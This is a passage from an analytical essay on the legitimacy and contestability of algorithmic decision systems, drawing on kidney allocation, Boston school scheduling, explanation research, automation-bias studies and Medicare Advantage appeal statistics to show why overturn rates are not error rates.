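Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every criticism in each of the eight systems, 56 combinations in all. They rated the evidence partial or circumstantial in 34 of these, including all seven for Velogica, a life-insurance tool. They attribute this to secretive developers and a lack of research rather than to weak criticisms, which is plausible but hard to check. The systems were also not a random sample. The review makes a good case that the problems recur in prominent systems but a weaker one that the next system will have them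 too, and Wang and colleagues do allow for exceptions.

Wang and colleagues narrowed their main claim over time. In their first draft (2022), they said the problems made predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the journal version (2024), they say the problems cause it to "fail on its own terms". They also changed what their criticisms challenge, from the legitimacy of deploying the systems to whether they should be deployed. Both versions put the burden on developers to show that a system is not harmful. On their project website, they still call such systems illegitimate by default.

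In their 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues adopt no particular theory of legitimacy. They treat accuracy, fairness and efficiency as minimum conditions, arguing that the public accepted these systems because of promises that they would meet them. Stone and Mittelstadt worry that this emphasis could make any system that met the conditions look legitimate, though they acknowledge that Wang and colleagues call the conditions necessary, not sufficient. Failure is a good reason to switch off a fraud model, but even if the model works, the claimant can still ask who decided that the benefit system should maximize recoveries.

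### Fair procedures when people disagree about the goal

Stone and Mittelstadt consider what could give a decision-maker the right to use such a system. Consent can give that right only if people are informed and have reasonable alternatives. A defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and poorer people generally have fewer alternatives, so consent is least convincing for the people who could be harmed most.

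Stone and Mittelstadt are more optimistic about *democratic authorisation*, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. This does not require a vote on every threshold. Legislatures already decide who may sell insurance and what discrimination is unlawful, and leave insurers to set premiums. But citizens must be able to contest their representatives' decisions through regular elections and appeals. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) also start from the individual and make political legitimacy depend on autonomy.

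The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on a more specific version of the problem in *Limits to Health Care* (1997). American health insurers were deciding which treatments to pay for, and patients had no agreed principle by which to judge them. People disagree, for instance, about whether to achieve the greatest total benefit or give everyone a fair chance of some benefit. Daniels and Sabin proposed that insurers could earn legitimacy through a procedure, which they called *accountability for reasonableness*. It has four conditions:

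- Publicity: the insurer makes its decisions and the reasons for them public.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting health needs with limited resources.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge decisions, and the insurer can revise them in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the insurer meets the other conditions.

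An appeal here can correct a mistake about one patient and also raise an argument that the insurer had not considered. The first two conditions would require the benefits office to publish that irregular earnings raise a claimant's score, and to defend this rule. A carer could then argue that the rule penalizes people for looking after relatives. Refunding her €500 without considering that argument would not be enough.

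The procedure deals better with missing reasons and the lack of a way to challenge decisions than with the complaint about who chose the target. An insurer could meet all four conditions even if no one had authorised it to ration care, and someone has to decide who counts as fair-minded. Daniels and Sabin hoped that published reasons would inform a wider democratic debate about limits. That would partly answer the complaint, but only if the debate can change what insurers do.

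### The case for judging by results

Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, tie legitimacy to results. In Stone and Mittelstadt's summary, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative would.

There is a strong case for this view. Suppose one rule for allocating organs would save 100 more people a year than another, but the second has had better consultation. The 100 additional people who die each year under the second rule have at least as serious a complaint as anyone left out of the consultation. They can't make that complaint, and their families will probably never know that another rule would have saved them. Consultation also takes time, during which the old rule continues to do harm, and it tends to favour people who are organised and confident.

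Debate does not guarantee good rules either. Barocas and colleagues discuss a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of how American housing authorities allocate assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with particularly heavy rent burdens, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose, and they rarely explained why. If they had trained a model, they would have had to state a target, which others could have criticised.

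Someone who holds this view can also support appeals that find enough errors to justify their cost, but would remove those that only cause delay.

Stone and Mittelstadt reply that good results can justify an exercise of power without making the power legitimate. Apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its laws against murder, but this did not give the regime a right to rule. Similarly, it might be right to keep a useful but unauthorised system running for now, while the question of who should control it is unresolved.

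Justifying an optimization by its "better results" assumes an agreed measure. If people disagree about whether total life-years matter more than equal chances, a higher total does not settle the dispute. The organisation claiming better results also usually relies on its own metrics, which may miss harms.

These replies have limits. A supporter of the results view can accept that metrics miss harms and ask for better evidence. The analogy with the friend's finances is also weaker than it looks, because the friend can manage his own money, while no patient can allocate a donated kidney to herself. Someone has to decide for everyone, and it would be strange to choose the decision-maker without asking how many patients would live. Results seem to matter a great deal to whether an institution should use a rule, but they are much weaker evidence that the institution may choose the goal alone.

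### When an appeal path makes a bad system look acceptable

Another objection is that appeals can help an unjust system survive. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish *descriptive* legitimacy, the public's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, from *normative* legitimacy, actually having that right. A decision-maker can have the first without the second. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. Stone and Mittelstadt think automated systems are especially likely to gain undeserved trust, because they seem objective, are often proprietary, and become so much a part of daily life that people stop questioning them.

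An appeal path could add to this trust, and experiments on perceived fairness have tested whether it does. The benefits office could appear to correct its mistakes by announcing that it upholds 80% of carers' appeals, while leaving out the 920 carers who owed nothing and paid anyway. Barocas and colleagues similarly argue that reducing racial differences in the error rates of facial analysis does not address fears that governments will use it for oppression, and may make the technology harder to oppose.

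But removing the appeals would be worse for the carers. Eighty of them would lose their refunds, and the office would lose its only records of a problem. Organisations also depend on public belief in their legitimacy, which gives critics some power over them. Stone and Mittelstadt mention the campaigns against Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour.

The objection is most convincing where an appeal can lead only to a case review. If the office published the outcomes by type of claimant, and a body with the power to withdraw the model had to respond to them, appeals could damage the system's reputation as well as protect it. Stone and Mittelstadt stress that some systems should be abolished rather than legitimated, and an appeal process should be able to result in abolition.

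### Kidney allocation in the United States

In American kidney allocation, people argued about a target before anyone adopted it, as David Robinson recounts in *Voices in the Code* (2022). Under the old rules, patients moved up the list for a deceased donor's kidney largely by waiting. This was easy to understand, but a kidney that could last for decades might go to someone with only a few years to live. A young patient might get a kidney that soon failed and have to rejoin the list.

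In 2007, the national transplant network's kidney policy committee presented a score called *life years from transplant*, or LYFT. It estimated how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one, counting a year on dialysis as worth less than a year with a working kidney. LYFT fits predictive optimization closely, unlike the Boston timetable discussed below, because it ranks individuals by a predicted outcome.

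Suppose three patients could all use the same kidney. In this invented example, much depends on the target. The table omits the adjustment for dialysis.

| Patient | Years expected with transplant | Years expected without | Years gained | Years already waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Aged 58 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Aged 66 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Three patients, aged 30, 58 and 66, need the same kidney. Maximizing life-years gives it to the 30-year-old, rewarding the longest wait gives it to the 58-year-old, and helping the person closest to death gives it to the 66-year-old. Better survival predictions would not help anyone choose between these goals.

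LYFT would have disadvantaged older patients most, along with many who had other illnesses such as diabetes. Patients and doctors objected at public meetings and in written comments. Some objected to the target itself, because it gave older people less chance of a transplant. Others objected to its incentives. Wang and colleagues explain that patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, so people who had looked after their kidneys for years would have been worse off. This was one reason the network abandoned the proposal. In 2011 it suggested matching most kidneys to patients of roughly the donor's age, but dropped that too after federal officials raised concerns about age discrimination.

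The rules that took effect in December 2014 were a compromise. They use predicted survival mainly for the best 20% of kidneys, which go first to the 20% of patients expected to live longest after a transplant. The prediction uses only four facts about the patient: age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. For most other kidneys, waiting time is still the main factor. It now counts from the start of dialysis even if a patient joined the list later, which helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had been slow to refer them. Patients who are very hard to match also gained priority.

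There is a serious case for LYFT, the rejected rule. Simulations suggested that the compromise would add roughly 8,000 life-years from each year's transplants compared with the old rules, and by the same predictions, a rule designed only to maximize life-years should add at least as many. The old rules also stayed in force during the debate, which took most of a decade, and some patients surely died who would have lived under LYFT. But the survival predictions were only moderately accurate, so some patients would have been asked to give up their chances for benefits that were only estimated.

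The public process missed some harms. Until 2022, hospitals could use a formula for kidney function that adjusted Black patients' results upwards. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and could delay the date from which their waiting time counted. The network banned the practice that year and then required hospitals to correct affected patients' waiting times.

### School start times in Boston

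Boston's school district tried something similar much faster. A bus can serve several schools in one morning only if they start at different times, so the cost of one school's start time depends on the start times of the others. *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019), by MIT researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, describes their solution. Roughly speaking, if school *i* starts at time *t*ᵢ, the transport cost is a sum of terms *c*ᵢⱼ(*t*ᵢ, *t*ⱼ) over pairs of schools. The district wanted to keep this cost down, let teenagers start later because early starts deprive them of sleep, and avoid late finishes for young children.

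In December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the first reform of start times in 30 years. Families saw the new times for their own schools only after the vote. Most schools would change their hours, and some elementary schools would start at 7:15 a.m. and finish in the early afternoon. Parents would have to pay for afternoon childcare or change their working hours, and local civil rights groups warned that families with the least flexible jobs would suffer most.

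Parents protested at public meetings, signed petitions and went to the press. About two weeks after the announcement, the superintendent withdrew the plan for the coming school year. The district kept the old start times and the same team's bus-routing algorithm, which didn't change start times and saved $5 million a year by using 50 fewer buses.

The School Committee had the legal authority to set the target, so the complaint about who chose it is weaker here than in the case of COMPAS. But the committee had approved general priorities before parents could see what these would mean for them. It was also hard to explain to a parent why her daughter's school had to start at 7:15, because the answer involved the start times of many other schools and the movements of hundreds of buses. The district could not easily grant an individual appeal either, because moving one school to 8:30 might have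 required changes at several others. Parents who wanted a different time for their own school in effect had to challenge the whole plan.

The case for the plan was strong too. It would have raised the share of high school students starting after 8:00 from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. Its defenders also argued that the old timetable gave the most convenient times disproportionately to whiter and better-off schools, and that the loudest parents did not speak for everyone. Unlike the kidney network, the district did not adopt a compromise, such as phasing in the changes or excluding the 7:15 starts. Most of the city's teenagers kept starting school before 8:00, under a timetable they had not been asked to approve either.

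## What does a person need to contest a decision, and does review correct it?

Unlike Boston's school district, the benefits office can reverse one decision without changing the others. Whether it reverses the right ones depends largely on how it reviews cases.

### What an effective case review requires

Suppose the office suspends the carer's payment on 1 June. She first needs *notice* that it has done so, that a model was involved and that she can object. Without it, she may mistake the missing money for a routine adjustment and never appeal.

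She also needs to know the reasons for the decision. If the letter mentions only an "unexplained discrepancy", she has to guess whether to send payslips, proof of address or a doctor's note about her parent. If it mentions the drop from €900 in March to nothing in April, she knows which months to document.

*Access to evidence* means that she can see the records the office used and add her own. Her employer may have reported the March shifts twice, and she can't find that out from a letter about irregular earnings, however clearly the office writes it.

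She needs enough *time* to gather evidence, and she needs the office to decide promptly. If her employer takes three weeks to reissue payslips, she will miss a ten-day deadline. If the office takes four months and keeps her benefit suspended meanwhile, she may pay the €500 just to get it back.

The case should go to a reviewer who did not make the decision. An official who approved the suspension has to admit a mistake to reverse it, and may read the payslips looking for reasons to uphold it. The reviewer also needs the authority to cancel the demand, restart the payment and correct the file. If she can only send a recommendation to the fraud team, the decision stays with people whose performance is judged by how much money they recover.

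Finally, the carer needs *a written answer* that records what the office accepted and why. If a caseworker only phones to say the matter is resolved, she has nothing to show when the model flags her again next year, and the office has no record of what the model got wrong.

*Beyond Explanation* identifies five ways a challenge can fail. People may not know why a decision was made against them, or they may have an explanation that they cannot check. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it, or face reviewers who follow no clear standards. They may also win and get no correction. Without published standards, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from identical payslips, and the carer who lost could not show that her reviewer was wrong. Most research has concentrated on the first problem, as has most regulation, which requires organisations to explain their decisions.

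### Why an explanation may not be enough

Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed 21 people with experience renting out their homes to tourists. She showed each of them a fictional letter from their city accusing them of renting illegally and mentioning a possible fine of €21,750. The scenario was based on a real system in Amsterdam that helps officials decide which reports of illegal rentals to investigate first. Participants also saw a list of the features that had raised their risk score. The top features were the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

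The list gave the owners little they could use to contest the decision. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant asked. An owner who had never rented out the property could not disprove her street code, and would have had to prove that something had not happened. Participants who saw a use for the list tended to have worked on fairness in AI. The others mostly wanted a justification, meaning the rule they had broken and proof that they had broken it.

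*Counterfactual explanations* are easier to understand. They describe a change that would have produced a different result, such as an income $5,000 higher. But many such statements can be true of one decision, and Huang and Grote argue that the ones useful for recourse are rarely the ones useful for contesting it. They discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. To build a discrimination case, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. More work experience might also have got him one, and an employer that wanted to avoid a lawsuit could have told him only that. Researchers call this *explanation hacking*.

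Employers would have to run many tests to disclose every relevant counterfactual. A model might treat a nonwhite woman the same if she were white or if she were a man, but differently if she were a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of changes as well as single ones. If *k* features can each be switched one way, there are 2ᵏ − 1 counterfactuals to test, or 31 for five features. Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Behm also had to show that his illness explained his low score and did not affect his work, and he had reports from previous jobs to support this. Another applicant with the same explanation might have no such reports.

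Freiesleben and colleagues identify a more basic limit. An explanation can reveal an error near a person's case without showing that the error is in that case. Suppose the office tells the carer that it would not have flagged her if she had earned €50 in April instead of nothing. A difference that small shouldn't matter, so she may reasonably conclude that the model has made a mistake. But the mistake could be that the model would not flag a claimant who earned €50, rather than that it flagged her.

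They prove similar results for two other common methods. *LIME* approximates the model around one case with a simple linear formula, which can reveal that a feature pushes the score in a surprising direction. *Anchors* finds a set of conditions that is nearly always enough to keep the decision the same. Either explanation can conflict with a person's sense of what should matter. Even if her intuition is right, the conflict shows at most that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, which is true of most models. An office could admit this and still have no reason to cancel her demand.

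### Evidence to open a file and evidence to overturn a decision

An error may be a good reason to review a decision even if no one has pinpointed it. Huang and Grote distinguish the *triggering standard*, which must be met to start a review, from the higher *overturn standard*, which must be met to reverse a decision.

The carer's 40% risk of concealment means that 60% of the people the office flags with records like hers have done nothing wrong. Error is a serious possibility even before she sends in any documents, so the office should open the file of anyone in her position who asks.

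To overturn the decision, she has to bring her risk below the office's threshold of 30%. Say she sends payslips for every shift, confirmed by her employer, and that 90% of honest claimants with such earnings could do this, compared with 20% of those hiding income. The probability that she is hiding income falls to

(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

and the office should cancel the demand. If all she has is a letter from her sister, which 60% of honest claimants and 50% of dishonest ones could produce, the probability only falls to about 0.36. The letter doesn't clear her, but it tells the reviewer to ask for the sister's work rota.

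Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like the payslips *overruling evidence*, because the original decision can be correct given the records and wrong once the new facts are included. They support its use with a theorem that optimal decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than those based on less. When every error counts equally, the theorem holds only for a threshold of one half. The office's threshold of 0.3 treats a missed fraudster as worse than a false accusation, so extra evidence lowers the weighted total of errors but may not lower their number.

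In practice, the office won't know the 90% and 20% figures. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that organisations rarely have a model that can assess whatever evidence a person brings. She has to argue that her evidence is relevant, and the review becomes something of a negotiation.

A second, simpler kind of evidence is an error in the record. If the employer did report the March shifts twice, and the model would not flag the corrected record, the office has no basis for the decision by its own standards. The easiest way to find such errors is to show people their records and ask whether they are right. Huang and Grote make this point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She might see a dozen counterfactuals without finding the error, but she would spot it immediately in the record.

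The third kind is *predictive multiplicity*, in which equally good models disagree about the same person. If engineers train the fraud model 100 times, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, 65 versions might flag the carer and 35 might not. One group is wrong about what her records warrant, so a version picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong, assuming her records are accurate.

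Freiesleben and colleagues include this among the grounds for reversing a decision. It seems a better reason to review the decision, because the disagreement does not show which group of models is right. Agreement would not prove much either. All 100 versions might flag the carer because none of them was given her payslips.

### A right to test the system

*Beyond Explanation* proposes *evidentiary rights*, which would let people test the system used to judge them without having to sue. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could ask for access to the model version used and submit up to 50 altered copies of her case. She would see the scores but not the model's internal workings. In the paper's example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

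Such a result would meet what Huang and Grote call the triggering standard, giving Maria grounds for an appeal. The employer would have to justify the difference, but she would not automatically get the job. Other grounds would include a shift of more than 15 percentile points after a change that should not matter, or at least three tests that fit a known pattern of discrimination.

Huang and Grote also want people to be able to ask their own questions of a model, but only a limited number, because unlimited queries could reveal private data or allow someone to copy the model. They doubt that most people would know what to ask. Behm, for example, knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realised that it was relevant to the personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing people with caseworkers who have legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, which would make a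 cheap form of explanation much more expensive. Many of the homeowners whom Yurrita Semperena interviewed wanted similar help from an independent third party. They also thought it unfair that an innocent person should have to do this work, and one wanted city employees to contest the model's output before sending the letter.

A right to test would help Maria more than it would help the carer. The fraud model responds to irregular earnings, as its designers intended, so the carer's queries would mostly show that she needs a steadier income. A dishonest claimant could use the same results to avoid detection. *Beyond Explanation* would allow tests of fraud systems only through licensed representatives. It matters more to the carer that someone with authority accepts payslips the model never received.

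The evidence for the proposal comes from 168 legal and regulatory disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a judgment or regulatory finding against the organisation, an injunction, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
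| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and those without it in 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost. The six challenges that failed despite full access were all against online platforms, and evidence did not help because the law did not recognise the claims. Section 230, a US law, protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

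Two of the cases show how access to information can affect a challenge. Software used by iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, rejected older applicants. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could compare results across many applicants, and it won a $365,000 settlement in 2023. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant could not check how COMPAS had weighed the information about him, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the use of his score in sentencing.

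These figures are weak evidence of how many more people would win if they had access. Lawyers turn down cases that they cannot prove, and judges may be readier to order disclosure when a case already looks strong, as *Beyond Explanation* recognises. The coding method also creates some of the link between access and winning. In borderline cases, the researcher recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general, but specific claims are more likely to succeed however people come by them. One person coded all the cases, only 11 of those without access had been resolved, and the counts differ slightly between the paper's tables. The study supports the modest conclusion that people who win have usually seen some evidence about the system.

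### Experiments on appeals and perceived fairness

Experiments can avoid this selection by assigning people to different procedures at random. But most experiments on appeals measure whether people think a procedure is fair, rather than whether it corrects mistakes.

Yurrita Semperena asked 267 online participants to judge a bank's treatment of Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application an algorithm had rejected. Each participant read one of 24 versions of the story, which varied in four ways:

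- Explanation: Kim either received none or learned how much each factor had counted and what would have changed the result.
- Human oversight: the process was fully automatic, or an employee checked decisions when the algorithm's confidence was low.
- Appeal: Kim had no appeal, could send new information to the original decision-maker, or could ask a different person to reconsider the same information.
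- Stakes: the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Explanations had a large effect on *informational fairness*, which is roughly how well people think the bank explained itself. They accounted for 22% of the variation left after setting aside the effects of the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.22). The effect did not seem to depend on what the loan was for. Offering an appeal improved *procedural fairness*, which is people's view of the process itself.

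In this experiment, human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight made no difference than if it did, which statisticians consider moderate evidence. But the employee saw only cases in which the algorithm was unsure. A later study in the same dissertation found that human involvement made decisions seem fairer. People's views also depended on who the human was, what kind of model the organisation used and where its data came from.

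These ratings don't show that an appeal would have corrected a mistake. The story never revealed whether Kim would have repaid the loan, so a reviewer had no right answer to reach. Participants judged a description of the appeal without seeing its result, so a bank that rejected every appeal could have received the same scores. The experiment also never combined new information with a new reviewer, although the carer needs both.

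An earlier experiment found that appeals did not improve even people's perceptions of decisions. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against Facebook's content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. The setting and appeals differed from the bank's, so the two results need not conflict, but together they give organisations little reason to assume that adding an appeal button will win people's trust.

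Vaccaro and colleagues also read what people wrote in their appeals. Besides disputing the decision, people objected to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system. Yurrita Semperena asked 58 people what they would contest about a rejected loan. Twenty-eight named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten named the use of AI. Such objections need a review of the system, which may be one reason why a better appeal form doesn't make people feel heard.

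Researchers would need cases where they know the right answer to find out whether reviews correct errors. In the invented benefits office, 100 wrongly flagged carers appeal and 80 win, so review corrects 80% of the errors that reach it. A reviewer who cancelled every demand would correct 100% of those errors, so a full test would also count the correctly flagged claimants who win.

### Do human reviewers defer to the system?

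Many policies rely on a human to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 of them and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask. He also thinks such policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and to blame the official overseeing the algorithm when something goes wrong. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm.

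Even experienced reviewers can defer strongly to automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

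A larger experiment tested decisions more like those of the benefits office. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues gave AI recommendations to 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

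People may defer to human advice as readily as to a machine's. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. A recent national scandal over childcare benefits may have made the civil servants warier than usual. If the finding is right, replacing the benefits office's model with a human investigator would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who saw the investigator's conclusion first might defer to that too.

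A natural reply is that appeals differ from these experiments. The radiologists and bank staff saw a recommendation, and nobody argued that it was wrong. In an appeal, a person points out a particular mistake to the reviewer, often with facts that the system lacked, and the reviewer may have clear authority to reverse the decision. On this view, the experiments are better evidence of how people monitor a machine than of how they settle a dispute.

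The best support for this comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault sometimes caused the screening tool to show staff the wrong risk score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff could not see that the score was wrong, but they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

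This shows that deference is not inevitable, but it only partly supports the reply. The hotline staff were making first decisions, not hearing appeals from families. They had both outside information and some authority, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, but they may not have caught most of the wrong scores. None of these studies compares reviewers who have new evidence and real authority with reviewers who lack them, on appeals where the right answer is known.

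The case for new evidence doesn't depend entirely on such a study. A careful, independent reviewer who applies the office's threshold will still uphold the demand if she has only the carer's original records. If she also has the payslips, she can reach a different decision, though she may still give too much weight to the score at the top of the file.

The office could measure how often that happens. It could mix old cases in which a full investigation has established the truth with new appeals, and hide the model's score from half its reviewers until they have written a provisional decision. If the reviewers who see the score first reject more of the innocent claimants, the office should stop showing it to them.

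## Who appeals, and what do overturned decisions reveal about the rest?

Even a perfect reviewer sees only the cases that people bring. Suppose the benefits office also decides new claims, and last year it refused 1,000 of them. A hundred people appealed and 80 won. These figures would not support a newspaper's claim that 80% of the refusals were wrong, or the office's reply that only 8% were, since the other 920 still stand.

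### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, which is 80% here. The error rate is the share of all refusals that were wrong, and it depends mostly on the 900 people who did not appeal. Let *u* be the share of those 900 whose claims the office should have accepted. If the reviewers are always right, the error rate is

(80 + 900*u*) / 1,000

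If the office was right to refuse everyone who did not appeal, *u* is 0 and the error rate is 8%. If it was wrong to refuse all of them, the error rate is 98%. The range is 90 percentage points wide because 90% of the people refused did not appeal. Even if all 100 appellants had won, the range would have been just as wide, from 10% to 100%.

Using the overturn rate as the error rate assumes that people who appeal and people who don't have equally good claims. Someone who knows she earns too much for the benefit has little reason to appeal, which would make *u* lower than 0.8. But illness, fear or a confusing letter can stop people with good claims too, perhaps more often than people with bad ones. The overturn rate therefore depends on how likely wrongly refused people are to appeal, compared with rightly refused people:

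wins / losses = (wrong refusals / right refusals) × (appeal rate of the wrongly refused / appeal rate of the rightly refused)

The office had four wins for every loss. Every row of the table below is consistent with that result.

| How often wrongly refused people appeal, compared with rightly refused people | Wrong refusals per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Half as often | 889 |
| Equally often | 800 |
| 4 times as often | 500 |
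| 10 times as often | 286 |
| 40 times as often | 91 |

Changes in the overturn rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the office writes a clearer refusal letter and people with hopeless claims stop appealing, the rate rises even though the office is making the same decisions as before.

Reviewers' mistakes widen the range further. The wrongly flagged carers also won 80 of 100 appeals, yet all 1,000 decisions about them were wrong. This 100% error rate is above the 98% limit because reviewers wrongly rejected 20 appeals.

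### Data that narrow the range

The surest way to narrow the range is to investigate a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If the office picks 200 of the 900 and finds that 60 were wrong, then *u* is about 30%, give or take 6 points for sampling error. The error rate is then between roughly 30% and 40%. Caseworkers would have to ask the 200 people for evidence, since the files may lack it.

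The office could also choose a random half of the people it refuses and offer them help with appealing. Without help, 50 of those 500 people would appeal and 40 would win. Suppose that with help, 200 appeal and 130 win. Then between 26% and 86% of the refusals in this half were wrong. Because the office chose the half at random, roughly the same range applies to all its refusals.

The reasons for reversals can also help find similar errors in other cases. If 30 of the 80 people who won had the same employer, and it had reported their wages twice, the office can look for that employer in the other 900 files. Statisticians can partly correct for groups that report problems less often than others, but only by making assumptions about why they do.

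American health insurance provides a real example of sampling. Medicare is federal insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run alternative. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per patient, so the insurer can profit by refusing care. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance, known as *prior authorization*. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that these insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016.

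The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the eligible files, with physicians when a case needed medical judgement. Investigators estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The 75% overturn rate on appeal covers other years and includes payment disputes, but the gap is still large. In 2018, insurers reversed 86,193 of 1.5 million prior authorization denials on appeal, so the error rate that year was at least just under 6%. The sample's 13% estimate is much closer to that minimum than to 75%.

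The estimate may be too low because the reviewers had only the records that insurers supplied. But federal guidance was too vague for the inspectors to say whether every one of these denials was improper. Even at 13%, these 15 insurers would issue about 85,000 such denials a year if every week resembled the sampled week.

The sample also showed why insurers had refused care. One refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because it had paid for a cane within the previous five years. Medicare's rules have no such limit, so the insurer could have refused walkers for the same reason to other patients who never appealed.

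### Who appeals in Medicare Advantage

The federal data for 2024 closely resemble those of the invented office. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

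The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admission to skilled nursing facilities, which help patients recover after an illness, injury or operation. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of admission requests. Patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials and won 95% of the appeals. The table applies the earlier calculation to both sets of figures and to traditional Medicare, where the government itself requires prior authorization for a few services.

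| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented benefits office | 10% | 80% | 8% | 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% | 95% |

The possible error rates of private insurers and the government overlap almost completely, so the gap between 80.7% and 28.7% doesn't show that private insurers make nearly three times as many mistakes. The calculation also treats every reversal as an original error. KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the required documents. In those cases the patient still had to wait, but the insurer may have had good reason to refuse the first request.

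In its skilled nursing report, the HHS Office of Inspector General rightly concluded from the 95% only that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and that this raised concerns about the denials nobody appealed. In a companion report, the office found that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals, so a single figure for all treatments can hide large differences.

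Denial rates can show patterns that don't depend on who appeals. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care for nursing home residents, compared with 11% for everyone else. The residents may have had different needs, and the HHS Office of Inspector General asked regulators to find out why the rates differed. It also found that naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, a higher rate than other contractors or insurers that handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

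Much less is known about the patients who don't appeal. Some go without the treatment and others pay for it themselves, so a denial that nobody appealed may have led to worsening health or a large bill. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. But insurers report totals for each government contract, which don't show who appealed, for which treatment, or whether software helped make the decision. KFF notes that insurers do use artificial intelligence to review requests.

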